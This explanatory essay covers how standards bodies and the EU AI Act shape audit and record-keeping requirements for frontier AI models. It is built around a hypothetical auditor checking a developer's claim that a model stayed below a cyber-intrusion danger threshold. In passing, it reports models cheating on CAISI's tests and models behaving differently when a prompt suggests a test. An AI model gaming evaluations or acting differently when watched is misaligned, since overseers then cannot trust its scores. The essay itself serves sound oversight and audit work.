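# How Standards Bodies Write Audit and Record-Keeping Requirements for Frontier AI Models

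## What standards bodies do, and what counts as a record of a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Laws identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, and some also use the developer's revenue. Developers keep records such as descriptions of the model, logs, test results, notes of decisions and the trained model itself. Mostly, each developer decides what to keep, for how long, and who may see it. Standards bodies, the organisations that write agreed technical rules for an industry, have begun to turn these practices into written requirements, and some laws have begun to refer to these requirements.

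### One claim, three years later

Suppose a developer has 400 tasks that test how well a model can break into computer systems. The developer uses 300 of them to find the prompts and settings that bring out the model's best performance, and holds back the other 100 for the final measurement. Its safety policy sets the danger threshold at 50 solved tasks out of 100. The model solves 38, so the developer announces that it is below the threshold and releases it. Three years later, an auditor has to check whether the announcement was true.

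The auditor first needs to know which model the developer tested, and a product name doesn't identify it precisely enough. *Best Practice* (2026), a testing guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it. The guide therefore asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact state of the test code and every test setting. Without these, the logs may be impossible to interpret or reproduce later.

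The next item is the weights, the numbers that training produced and that make up the model. The auditor needs them, along with the code and the settings, to run the test again, and without them can only read what the model wrote three years ago. The second score will probably differ a little from the first, since a model's outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

The auditor also needs the test set, the prompts and any tools the model could use, both to repeat the test and to judge how hard the developer tried to get a high score. A score of 38 is reassuring only if the developer tried hard to get a higher one, because a model that solves 38 tasks with a careless prompt might solve 55 with a good one. The International Network asks evaluators to record the settings they tried, the ones they discarded and the reasons for their final choice. This may be the most valuable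 record for a claim that a model is below the threshold, and a busy team can easily throw it away. The guide leaves tests of AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) largely to other documents, although it suggests that many of the practices carry over. An intrusion test would often involve an agent, so the auditor would also want the software around the model and the configuration of the closed environment in which it worked.

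The raw outputs are another part of the record. If the 100 tasks are independent and the model attempts each of them once, the usual 95% confidence interval for the score is 0.38 ± 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100), or about 28.5 to 47.5 per cent, which is slightly below the threshold. A second AI model often grades the answers. If it had wrongly failed three correct answers, the true score would be 41 per cent and the interval would reach 50.6 per cent. Only someone with both the answers and the grader's logs could find those three errors.

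Reading full transcripts also reveals problems that don't show up in averages. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for frontier AI testing, refers to cases in which the centre's staff used transcript-analysis tools to find models cheating on its tests. Cheating raises a score, so in this example it would make the developer's claim look weaker than it is. The auditor should worry about errors that lower the score and make the claim look stronger than it is, such as refusals, misread instructions, a badly configured server, or a model that behaves differently because something in the prompt suggests a test.

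Last, the auditor needs a record of who made the release decision, when they made it, which results they had, and what the threshold was then. If the developer set the threshold at 50 after seeing the result of 38, the claim means much less.

The International Network's guide recommends that evaluators keep full logs, but it sets no retention period (the minimum time for which someone must keep a record). The guide is also written more for outside evaluators than for developers. A developer could delete all its logs after a year without breaking any rule in the guide, though doing so would go against its advice.

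### Five kinds of record

The auditor's list sorts into five kinds of record, which differ in who produces them and in what they let a later reader do.

| Kind of record | In the example | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Description of the model, version history, test plan, danger threshold, release decision | Establish what the developer claimed, and who decided |
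| Event logs | Time-stamped entries that systems write as they run: training jobs, edits to the test code, access to the weights | Put events in order, for instance the threshold before the score |
| Test evidence | The tasks, prompts, tools, settings, raw outputs and grades | Score the answers again |
| The model itself | The weights and the software needed to run them | Run the test again, or run a better one |
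| Audit papers | The auditor's own samples, calculations, notes and conclusions | Let a later reviewer check the auditor |

Engineers use the word "log" for both the transcript of a test and the running record of a computer system's activity. The table lists the transcript as test evidence and the running record as an event log. A rule that requires "logs" may cover only one of them.

Keeping a record is also different from vouching for it. Retention means keeping the raw outputs so that they still exist in, say, three years. Attestation is a signed statement by a named party that something about a record or a model is true, for example that these are the complete, unaltered outputs of the final test. If a developer keeps every file but nobody will sign for them, the auditor must work out alone whether the set is complete. If a senior executive signs a statement that the score was 38 but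 the company deletes the outputs, the auditor knows who is responsible for the claim but can't check it. A requirement to attest is easy to meet and tempting to write, but without a matching duty to retain the records, the auditor has to take the signed statement on trust.

### Who writes the standards

In the United States the central body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST does research, publishes guidance and takes part in standards committees, but it does not regulate AI developers. Its centre for frontier AI testing and standards is CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a 2026 commentary, says the centre has strong technical staff but points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to them. NIST's best-known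 product in this field, the AI Risk Management Framework, is also voluntary.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international standards. They run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, and its subcommittee SC 42 writes the standards on AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) assigns SC 42 the whole AI ecosystem and the task of guiding other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. According to ISO, SC 42 dates from 2017 and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. ISO also lists the committees and organisations that exchange documents with SC 42, including ISO's committee on conformity assessment (the checking of a product, process or organisation against stated requirements), its subcommittee on archives and records management, and the European Commission. Specialists in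 auditing and long-term record-keeping therefore have access to SC 42's drafts, though they may not use it.

Countries vote in SC 42, each through a national body that relies on a national committee. The private sector leads the US committee, INCITS/AI. A frontier developer has no vote of its own in SC 42, but it can send experts to its national committee, where they sit beside people from other firms, universities and government. NIST is in much the same position. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft that NIST plans to submit to INCITS/AI, describes NIST as one voice among many in both INCITS/AI and SC 42.

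European countries' national standards bodies are members of CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC also publish some standards in parallel with ISO. European standards carry the letters EN and, according to ISO's glossary, are mandatory for CEN members. This means that the national bodies must adopt them as their own standards, but the duty does not extend to companies.

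### From proposal to publication

All of these bodies produce voluntary consensus standards. A committee of interested parties agrees on the text, and nobody has to follow it unless a contract or law requires it. The current edition of the ISO/IEC Directives sets out the procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). Countries that take an active part in a committee are called participating members, or P-members, and they have most of the influence.

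| Stage | Document | Time allowed | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | Up to 24 months | The committee finds the subject ripe for a proposal |
| Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | 12-week ballot, sometimes 8 | Two-thirds of the P-members voting approve, and at least four or five of them nominate experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | No fixed period | The working group reaches consensus |
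| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | 8 to 16 weeks for comments | The chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft (DIS) | 12-week vote | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | 6-week vote | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | International Standard | 6 weeks | Staff correct errors and publish |

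These votes exclude abstentions and negative votes submitted without reasons. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders must hear a sustained objection and try in good faith to resolve it. In SC 42, one country, or one company working through its country, can therefore slow a strict record-keeping rule but cannot block it alone.

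Anyone who wants to change the substance of a standard has to do so by the enquiry stage. According to ISO, national members circulate the draft at that stage to the widest possible range of people in their countries and base their vote on the comments. At the final-draft stage, members can only accept or reject the draft, and the committee keeps any technical comments for the next revision. If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical change, it is published without a final vote.

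The default ballots and comment periods add up to 38 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6), excluding time spent drafting and answering comments. ISO/IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. If a committee had opened a project on test evidence on the day our developer released its model, the text could, under these rules, still be waiting for its final vote when the auditor arrives. A committee that cannot settle the technical issues in time may publish an intermediate document, called a Technical Specification, while it works towards a full standard.

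### "Shall", "should" and "may"

The verb in a standard's provision determines whether the provision is binding. The drafting part of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021) reserves "shall" for requirements, which a user must meet without deviation before claiming conformity to the document. It uses "should" for recommendations, "may" for permission, and "can" for possibilities or capabilities. Drafters keep "must" for constraints from outside the standard, such as a law of nature or a country's laws.

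The choice between "shall" and "should" affects which records an auditor can expect to find. If a standard says that a developer "shall" retain raw outputs for five years, a developer without them cannot truthfully claim conformity, but it can if the standard says "should". In the NIST draft, the template for describing a model has eight main fields, and only the one that identifies the model is "required". The field for evaluation results is "optional", although a more detailed default profile in an annex adds further requirements. Amironesei and Dunietz also explain that "shall" in their text expresses no regulatory intent and specifies only what a voluntary adopter must do before calling a document conformant.

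A second drafting rule, in the 2021 Directives, limits committees to requirements that can be objectively verified. It excludes phrases like "sufficiently strong" and any claim about a product's reliability that no known test could settle in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee is not a substitute for such a test. Applied to frontier models, "the developer shall keep adequate test evidence" fails the rule, and "the developer shall keep the prompts, settings and outputs of every test that it cites in a release decision" probably passes. "The model shall be safe" fails because no agreed test exists. This seems to be one reason why standards writers are drawn to record-keeping. An auditor can verify that a file exists, is complete and has the right date, even though the science of testing is unsettled. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from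 January 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

The rule also has a drawback, because a committee can end up with requirements that are easy to verify but provide little information about danger. For example, a complete record of a badly designed test would satisfy them.

### Certification and accreditation

ISO and IEC write standards and leave the checking to others. A developer can check itself and declare that it conforms, let a customer check, or pay an independent certification body to audit it. If the auditors are satisfied, the certification body issues a certificate, which is written confirmation that the developer conforms.

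Because a certifier is paid by the company it examines, an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, assesses whether the certifier is competent and impartial for a particular kind of work. It can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. Accreditation bodies examine one another under international agreements, so that a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate issued in another. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for bodies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for those that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17011 for accreditation bodies.

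The assurance the chain provides depends on the standard at its start. ISO/IEC 42001, the main AI standard open to certification, is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how any single product performs. A certificate under it could assure our auditor that the developer had a procedure for testing models and keeping the results, but it would not confirm the 38. Accreditation would not confirm it either, because it shows only that the certifier is fit to check what the standard requires.

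### Four ways in which a voluntary standard comes to bind

A standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. ISO/IEC state this in their drafting rules, and add that legislation or a contract can create the obligation by referring to the standard. European law has a special form of such reference, and courts can also create an obligation.

A standard can become binding without legislation if a government department or a large customer writes it into its terms of purchase, since a supplier that wants the business then has to comply. Card payments are a precedent. The big card companies created a common security standard, PCI DSS, and use their contracts with banks to impose it on merchants around the world that take cards. The standard requires businesses to keep their audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. The card companies can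 impose these terms because no merchant can easily do without cards. A buyer of AI services has that kind of leverage over a frontier developer only if it is very large or can go elsewhere.

Citing a standard in law is more direct, because the legislature or a regulator makes compliance a legal duty. American boiler standards became binding this way. After a boiler explosion in 1905 killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, the state passed its own boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then wrote a common code, first published in 1915, which most states have since written into law. The code combines retention with attestation by having both the manufacturer and an authorised inspector sign a data report for each pressure vessel, and AI standards might copy this. The analogy is limited because engineers knew how to test a boiler's strength when the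 states adopted the code, while nobody has an equally settled test for a dangerous capability.

To create a harmonised standard, the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard in support of an EU law and, if the result is acceptable, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company can comply in another way, but then it has to demonstrate compliance from scratch. Most companies follow the standard because it is easier, so it becomes close to compulsory in practice. The AI Act relies on this mechanism, which gives JTC 21's drafting choices unusual weight. If a harmonised standard on record-keeping left out raw test outputs, a developer could delete them and keep the presumption.

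The last route is a lawsuit over harm from a product. The court may have to decide whether the maker took reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what a careful maker would have done. The evidence is not conclusive either way, since a court can find that a whole industry was careless. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), who write for KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety in standards, warn committees that judges and contractual partners may conclude that a company knew the relevant content of a standard and had to observe it. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving it out. A developer that ignores a recommendation to keep its logs is therefore taking some legal risk, though nobody can say how much until a court has heard such a case.

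## 2018 to 2023: voluntary documentation enters the first AI management frameworks

Researchers wrote the first formats for AI records several years before any standards committee finished a text on the subject. They wanted developers to tell users what a dataset or model was good for, so the formats lack much of what an auditor arriving three years later would need.

### Datasheets and model cards

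In March 2018 Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, several of them then at Microsoft, circulated *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal for documenting the data used to train models. They took the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a list of questions in seven groups: why the dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, which uses it suits, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

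A few of the questions would help someone examining the dataset later. Creators say whether they saved the raw data along with the cleaned version and whether they will keep hosting older versions, though "no" is an acceptable answer to both. The only question about retention periods concerns a maximum, since it asks whether the creators promised the people in the dataset to delete their data after a fixed time.

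Gebru and colleagues write that their questions are not prescriptive, and that a datasheet does not replace version tracking or prove what a dataset contains. They also tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when they were grouped in one section. After advice from outside lawyers, the researchers replaced direct questions about legal compliance with questions about the underlying facts. They concede that a datasheet can expose its owner to legal risk, which gives the owner a reason to include little detail.

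The comparison with electronics is also imperfect because AI had no international test standards in 2018. Component datasheets complement such standards, many of them from the IEC. A buyer who doubts a figure on a capacitor's datasheet can look up how the manufacturer should have measured it, while a reader of an AI datasheet had only the author's word for what it claimed.

Later that year, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for trained models. A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, which cover the model's version and date, its intended uses, the metrics, the evaluation and training data, the results, and ethical and practical caveats. Its main novelty was breaking down the results by groups of people. One sample card showed that a program for detecting smiles in photographs wrongly labelled older men as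 smiling far more often than it did other groups. Another compared two versions of a detector for toxic comments, which behaved so differently that Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release.

If our developer had filled in a model card for the model that solved 38 of 100 intrusion tasks, the auditor would learn the version, the name of the test, the score and perhaps a confidence interval. The card's field for decision thresholds is for cut-offs such as the score above which a program labels a face as smiling. The card has no field for a level of danger, for full transcripts or for the prompts that the developer tried and discarded. The format also recommends test data that outsiders can use. This works for photographs of faces, but if a developer published its 100 intrusion tasks, they could end up in the training data of later models. For proprietary training data, the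 format requires only a few basic details.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, so they suggested combining cards with outside audits and adversarial testing.

According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), each format has been cited more than 2,000 times, and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, adopted model cards. But *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for cards written by AI systems, cites a large 2024 survey by Liang and others that found the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. An auditor would probably read those sections first. *EvalCards* (2025) adds that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose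 models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

### System cards and the White House commitments

Frontier developers moved beyond the two-page format and began to publish system cards, which describe a model together with the safeguards around it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, released with the model in March 2023, was about 60 pages long. It described the work of more than 50 outside experts who had probed the model for dangerous uses. It also disclosed that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested earlier versions of the model for the ability to copy itself and acquire resources, but never had access to the released version. That disclosure would help an auditor, because it shows that the test results came from a different model. However, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training compute and how its dataset was built from the accompanying technical report,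 citing competition and safety.

A system card gives the developer's conclusions and some sample outputs, but the developer holds the evidence. In 2023, no law or standard specified which tests a developer had to report in a card or required the developer to keep the transcripts behind it.

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, to share information about risks, and to publish a report on each significant new model. The reports would cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. Several of the promises, including the one to publish reports, applied only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading models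 of the time. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

The commitments mentioned model weights only as something to protect from theft and insider threats. A developer could securely delete a model's weights on the day it retired the model without breaking them. No company promised to keep logs, raw outputs or test sets for any length of time, and the text named no inspector. A company that publicly broke a commitment might face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission, but that threat is much weaker than a duty to keep records.

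A published card also contains little information about the organisation behind it, such as who may stop a release, who checks the testers, or what happens when someone finds a mistake. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023, address these organisational matters.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists 72 desired outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture. "Map" establishes what a system is for, whom it could harm and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "Manage" covers decisions about the risks, including whether to release the system. In our example, Govern makes the executives responsible for the release decision, Map identifies computer intrusion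 as a risk and sets the tolerance at 50 tasks, Measure produces the test result of 38, and Manage covers the decision to release.

More than half of the 72 outcomes contain some form of the word "document", but none specifies how long to keep a document. Four of the outcomes matter most to an auditor.

Govern 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems. The auditor would ask for the inventory and look for the tested model in it. A frontier developer might have dozens of versions of one model, some fine-tuned and some compressed. An inventory with one line per product would arguably be enough to meet Govern 1.6, but it wouldn't show the auditor which version solved 38 tasks.

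Govern 1.7 recommends processes for retiring AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. It does not specify whether to keep the weights. The Playbook, NIST's online companion to the framework, suggests a policy on where and for how long to store retired models and related material. This is the closest the framework and its companions come to a provision on preserving weights, and it leaves the storage period to the organisation.

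Under Measure 2.1, the organisation documents its test sets, metrics and details of its testing tools. An auditor would receive a good description of the test, but Measure 2.1 does not mention the model's answers.

Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, "and/or" independent assessors. An expert from another team in the same organization would therefore satisfy it.

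An organisation can't fail NIST's framework, because its outcomes describe what is desirable without using "shall" to require it. NIST tells users that the actions are not a checklist and that users may select the categories that suit their resources. An auditor could report which outcomes a developer had adopted, but could not declare the developer in breach.

In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which applies the framework to generative models through just over 200 suggested actions. According to myctrl.tools' *GV-1.5-003*, a page in an online catalogue of controls, one of these actions is to maintain "a document retention policy to keep history" for testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and for methods of making digital content transparent. The action sets no minimum retention period, so a policy of deleting everything after 30 days would satisfy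 it. "History" could also mean either a table of past test scores or a full set of transcripts.

The Profile, as quoted by the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that maps such texts onto security controls, also suggests that an organisation establish a test plan and a response policy before it develops highly capable models. The plan would cover offensive cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. A developer that followed both suggestions thoroughly would have a dated plan from before the test and a full history from after it. The auditor could then check that the threshold of 50 was set before the score of 38 was recorded.

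NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to notices on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page in June 2026 and its AI resource centre in July. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which concerns record-keeping. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a blog post for risk managers and a weak source, describes the four functions as intact. No revised text seems to have appeared by late 2026, and NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), still refers to the existing framework's call for testing.

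The 72 outcomes do not mention event logs, and the revision might not add them, though NIST may cover them elsewhere. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans that could extend the agency's general log-management guidance to events in a model's life cycle, provenance and forensic evidence.

### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

SC 42's *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Management system* (ISO/IEC 42001, 2023) is stricter than NIST's framework because it contains requirements. These apply to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI. CEN approved the text unchanged as a European standard on 13 March 2026 and gave national standards bodies until September 2026 to adopt it. Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because that depends on a citation in the Official Journal.

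The clause numbers, clause titles and much of the wording come from a template that ISO's management system standards share, so an auditor who knows the standards for quality or information security will find the record-keeping clauses in the usual places. The key term is "documented information", which ISO/IEC define as information that an organisation has to control and maintain, in any format, including "evidence of results achieved (records)". A test transcript fits that definition easily, but a set of model weights fits it badly because the weights are the thing being tested and don't by themselves show a result.

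| Clause or control | What it requires of the developer | What an auditor would ask for in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1, 8.2 and 8.3: risk assessment and treatment | Set risk criteria, keep the results of assessments, have managers approve the remaining risk | The criteria in force on the release date, the assessment with the score of 38, the approval |
| 7.5: documented information | Date, approve and protect documents, control versions, settle retention and disposal | The retention schedule, and every version of the danger threshold |
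| 9.2: internal audit | Audit the system at planned intervals with impartial auditors, keep evidence of the results | The audit programme and reports, and evidence that the auditors had not run the test themselves |
| 9.3: management review | Have top management review the system at planned intervals, keep evidence of the outcome | Minutes that show what the leaders heard about testing and what they decided to change |
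| 10.2: corrective action | Correct failures, look for their causes, keep evidence of both | The file on any known grading error |
| A.6.2.4: verification and validation | Define and document test measures and the criteria for using them | The test plan |
| A.6.2.7: technical documentation | Decide what each group of interested parties needs, and provide it | The list of groups, and the documents that each one received |
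| A.6.2.8: event logs | Decide in which phases to log events, at a minimum while the system is in use | The logging policy and a sample of the logs |

Corrective action is probably the most useful of these to our auditor. Suppose an internal audit found, a month after the release, that the grading model had marked three correct answers wrong. If the developer's procedures called for accurate grading, this would be a nonconformity. The developer would have to correct the score to 41, find out why the grader erred, check whether the same fault had affected other tests, and keep evidence of the error and its response. The auditor could then read about the error even if the transcripts were gone, provided somebody had looked at them while they existed.

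ISO/IEC let an organisation conduct an internal audit with its own staff or hire an external party, provided that the auditors are objective and impartial. The auditors check the developer against both the standard and the developer's own rules.

The last three rows of the table come from Annex A, a list of 38 controls, or measures for managing risks. The developer compares its measures with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", which names the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A frontier developer with millions of users could leave out the control on event logs, but it would struggle to justify doing so. Even if it included the control, it could log very little, because the minimum covers only the period when the system is in use. That minimum excludes training jobs, edits to the test code and access to the weights before release,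 which are the events that would have shown whether the threshold came before the score.

Developers have similar discretion over technical documentation. The developer decides what customers, partners and authorities need, and might conclude that customers need a model card and authorities need whatever the law requires. An auditor can check that the developer made this decision and delivered the documents, but it is harder to audit whether the decision was a good one.

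In a crosswalk, NIST matched each outcome in its framework with clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It matched the outcome on independent assessors with the clauses on the internal audit programme and on assessing risks and impacts. It matched the outcome on decommissioning only with the control on operation and monitoring. The international standard therefore seems to have no control devoted to retiring a model, which is when a developer decides whether to keep the weights.

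### The auditor's visit under both texts

Neither text fixes a retention period. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to "retain" certain information and to address retention and disposal, and a control on impact assessments requires the developer to keep the results for a period that the developer sets. Neither text requires anyone to keep model weights or sets a test result that a model has to meet.

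A developer could adopt the whole NIST framework, hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, and keep reports and approvals for five years but test outputs for only one. When the auditor arrived, the developer could produce the dated threshold, the test plan, the report with the score of 38, the manager's approval and two years of internal audits. These records would show who decided what and when, and provide much more than a model card would. But the test outputs would be gone, and quite possibly the weights too. Although the developer would have broken no rule, the auditor could not score the answers again without the outputs or repeat the test without the weights.

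The developer's records could have been just as orderly if the score had been 62. ISO/IEC 42001 requires criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but the developer chooses them. The standard also requires managers to approve whatever risk remains after treatment. The developer could add safeguards, record why it thought these reduced the risk enough, obtain the approval and release the model. NIST's framework is worded slightly more strongly. It calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance.

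The international standard does partly constrain a developer that has written a strict rule for itself. If the schedule had required the developer to keep the outputs for five years and somebody deleted them after one, an auditor could report a nonconformity. A careful company can therefore use the standard to bind its future managers. The standard constrains a careless company much less, because the company can write a schedule that is easy to follow.

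### Whether the developer should decide

The best argument for this flexibility is that the texts have to serve very different organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 applies both to a frontier developer and to a small firm that uses a chatbot to answer letters. The small firm has no model weights, so a rule on preserving them would be irrelevant to it. Fixed retention periods can also conflict with other duties. Privacy law sometimes requires deletion, and the datasheet's question about promises reflects this. Legal retention periods also differ between countries.

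The argument is even stronger for test results, because there was no agreed measure of dangerous capability. A committee that needed three years to agree on a test and a passing score might well have published them after every new model could already pass the test or everyone had stopped using it.

A developer required to keep records that its engineers find useless will keep them badly. Gebru and colleagues concluded that people would probably create datasheets only if the task fitted into their existing workflows, and that no single format suited everyone.

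The developer has poor incentives to decide well how long to keep records. It pays for storage and carries the legal risk if a record is embarrassing, while most of the benefit goes to auditors, regulators and the public. Outsiders also cannot easily see what it decided, because a certificate looks the same whether the company keeps its test outputs for a month or for ten years. A buyer has to ask for the retention schedule, and the developer may decline to show it.

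The argument from variety is also weaker for retention than for test results. The card companies require corner shops and airlines alike to keep audit logs for 12 months, so a single minimum can work across very different businesses when the record is simple enough. Test outputs are fairly simple and cheap to store. If an agent wrote a million tokens (word fragments, at roughly four characters each) on each of the 100 final tasks, the plain text would take up about 400 megabytes, which fits on a phone. Few intrusion tasks contain anyone's personal data, so privacy law would seldom prevent the outputs from being kept.

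A committee could therefore have required every developer to keep the outputs behind a release decision for a fixed number of years, without specifying the test or the passing score. Such a rule would have met ISO and IEC's own demand for requirements that an auditor can objectively verify. It would have placed almost no burden on the small firm with the chatbot, which releases no models. The argument is weaker for weights, because a developer that keeps old weights must also protect them from theft and maintain software that can run them.

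## 2024 to 2026: European law sets retention periods and calls for logging standards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, limits developers' discretion over retention by setting minimum periods for several kinds of record. It relies on standards committees to decide what a log should contain. Most of these rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and not to the frontier models that may run inside them. Frontier developers have separate duties under the Act, and a code of practice supplies most of the detail.

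### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use or if it is part of a product covered by the laws in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mentions recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure under Annex III, and medical devices, toys and lifts under Annex I. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that places it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

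Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German technical association, explains that the logs must help people detect emerging risks and significant modifications, follow the system's performance after sale, and monitor its use. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match passers-by against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems must work out for themselves which events to record.

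Article 12 requires systems to be able to log events, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs. Both must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 18 requires providers to keep certain documents for ten years after placing the system on the market. These are the technical documentation, the quality management documentation, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies, the certifiers that governments authorise to check products against EU law.

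Suppose a firm starts selling a recruitment system in December 2027. The system rejects an applicant in January, and she complains in September. If six months was an appropriate period, the firm and the employer may both have deleted the log of her rejection by then. Until December 2037, however, the firm must keep the document that explains how the system logs rejections. An authority could therefore study the design of the log but be unable to find out what happened to her.

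The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" should lead a seller of recruitment software to keep logs for more than six months, since it should know that some complaints arrive late. But the Act gives no method for working out the period, and a busy provider may keep logs only for the six-month minimum. That is half the period card companies require, even for small shops.

The condition about control matters when the system runs on another company's model. The employer may hold the final decisions, the software firm may hold the prompts and tool calls, and the frontier developer may hold a record of what the model received and produced. Articles 19 and 26 do not require the frontier developer to keep that record, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment system.

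### What the Act asks of frontier developers

Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models. According to Legal 500, its duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

Article 53 requires the developer to draw up technical documentation that includes the training and testing process and evaluation results. The developer must keep it up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of its training data, the computation used in training, and the energy consumed.

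The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers of these models must describe their evaluation strategies in detail in the model's documentation, including criteria, metrics and results, and, where applicable, their adversarial testing. Article 55 requires them to evaluate the models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", to document adversarial tests, and to track, document and report serious incidents. In 2024, hardly any standardised protocols existed for evaluating dangerous capabilities.

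Article 53 sets no retention period. Article 54 requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation available for ten years after the model's release. A European developer such as Mistral needs no representative, so neither article sets a period for it. This is probably an oversight, because there is no obvious reason to let European companies discard their documents sooner.

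If the developer that announced a score of 38 out of 100 intrusion tasks were based in California, its representative would still have a description of the test and its result after three years. But Articles 53 to 55 don't mention raw outputs or model weights. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a model and evaluate it, but if the developer has retired the model and deleted its weights, the Commission can't test it.

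### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 until harmonised standards exist. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The code also sets several periods that the Act does not specify.

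| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and quality management documentation | Provider of a high-risk system | 10 years after the system reaches the market | Article 18 |
| Automatic logs | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system, each for the logs it controls | 6 months, or longer if the purpose calls for it | Articles 19 and 26 |
| Copy of the Annex XI documentation | EU representative of a non-European model developer | 10 years after the model reaches the market | Article 54 |
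| Earlier versions of the model documentation | Signatory of the code | 10 years after the model reaches the market | Transparency chapter |
| Descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safety measures | Signatory whose model has systemic risk | 10 years after the model reaches the market | Safety and security chapter |
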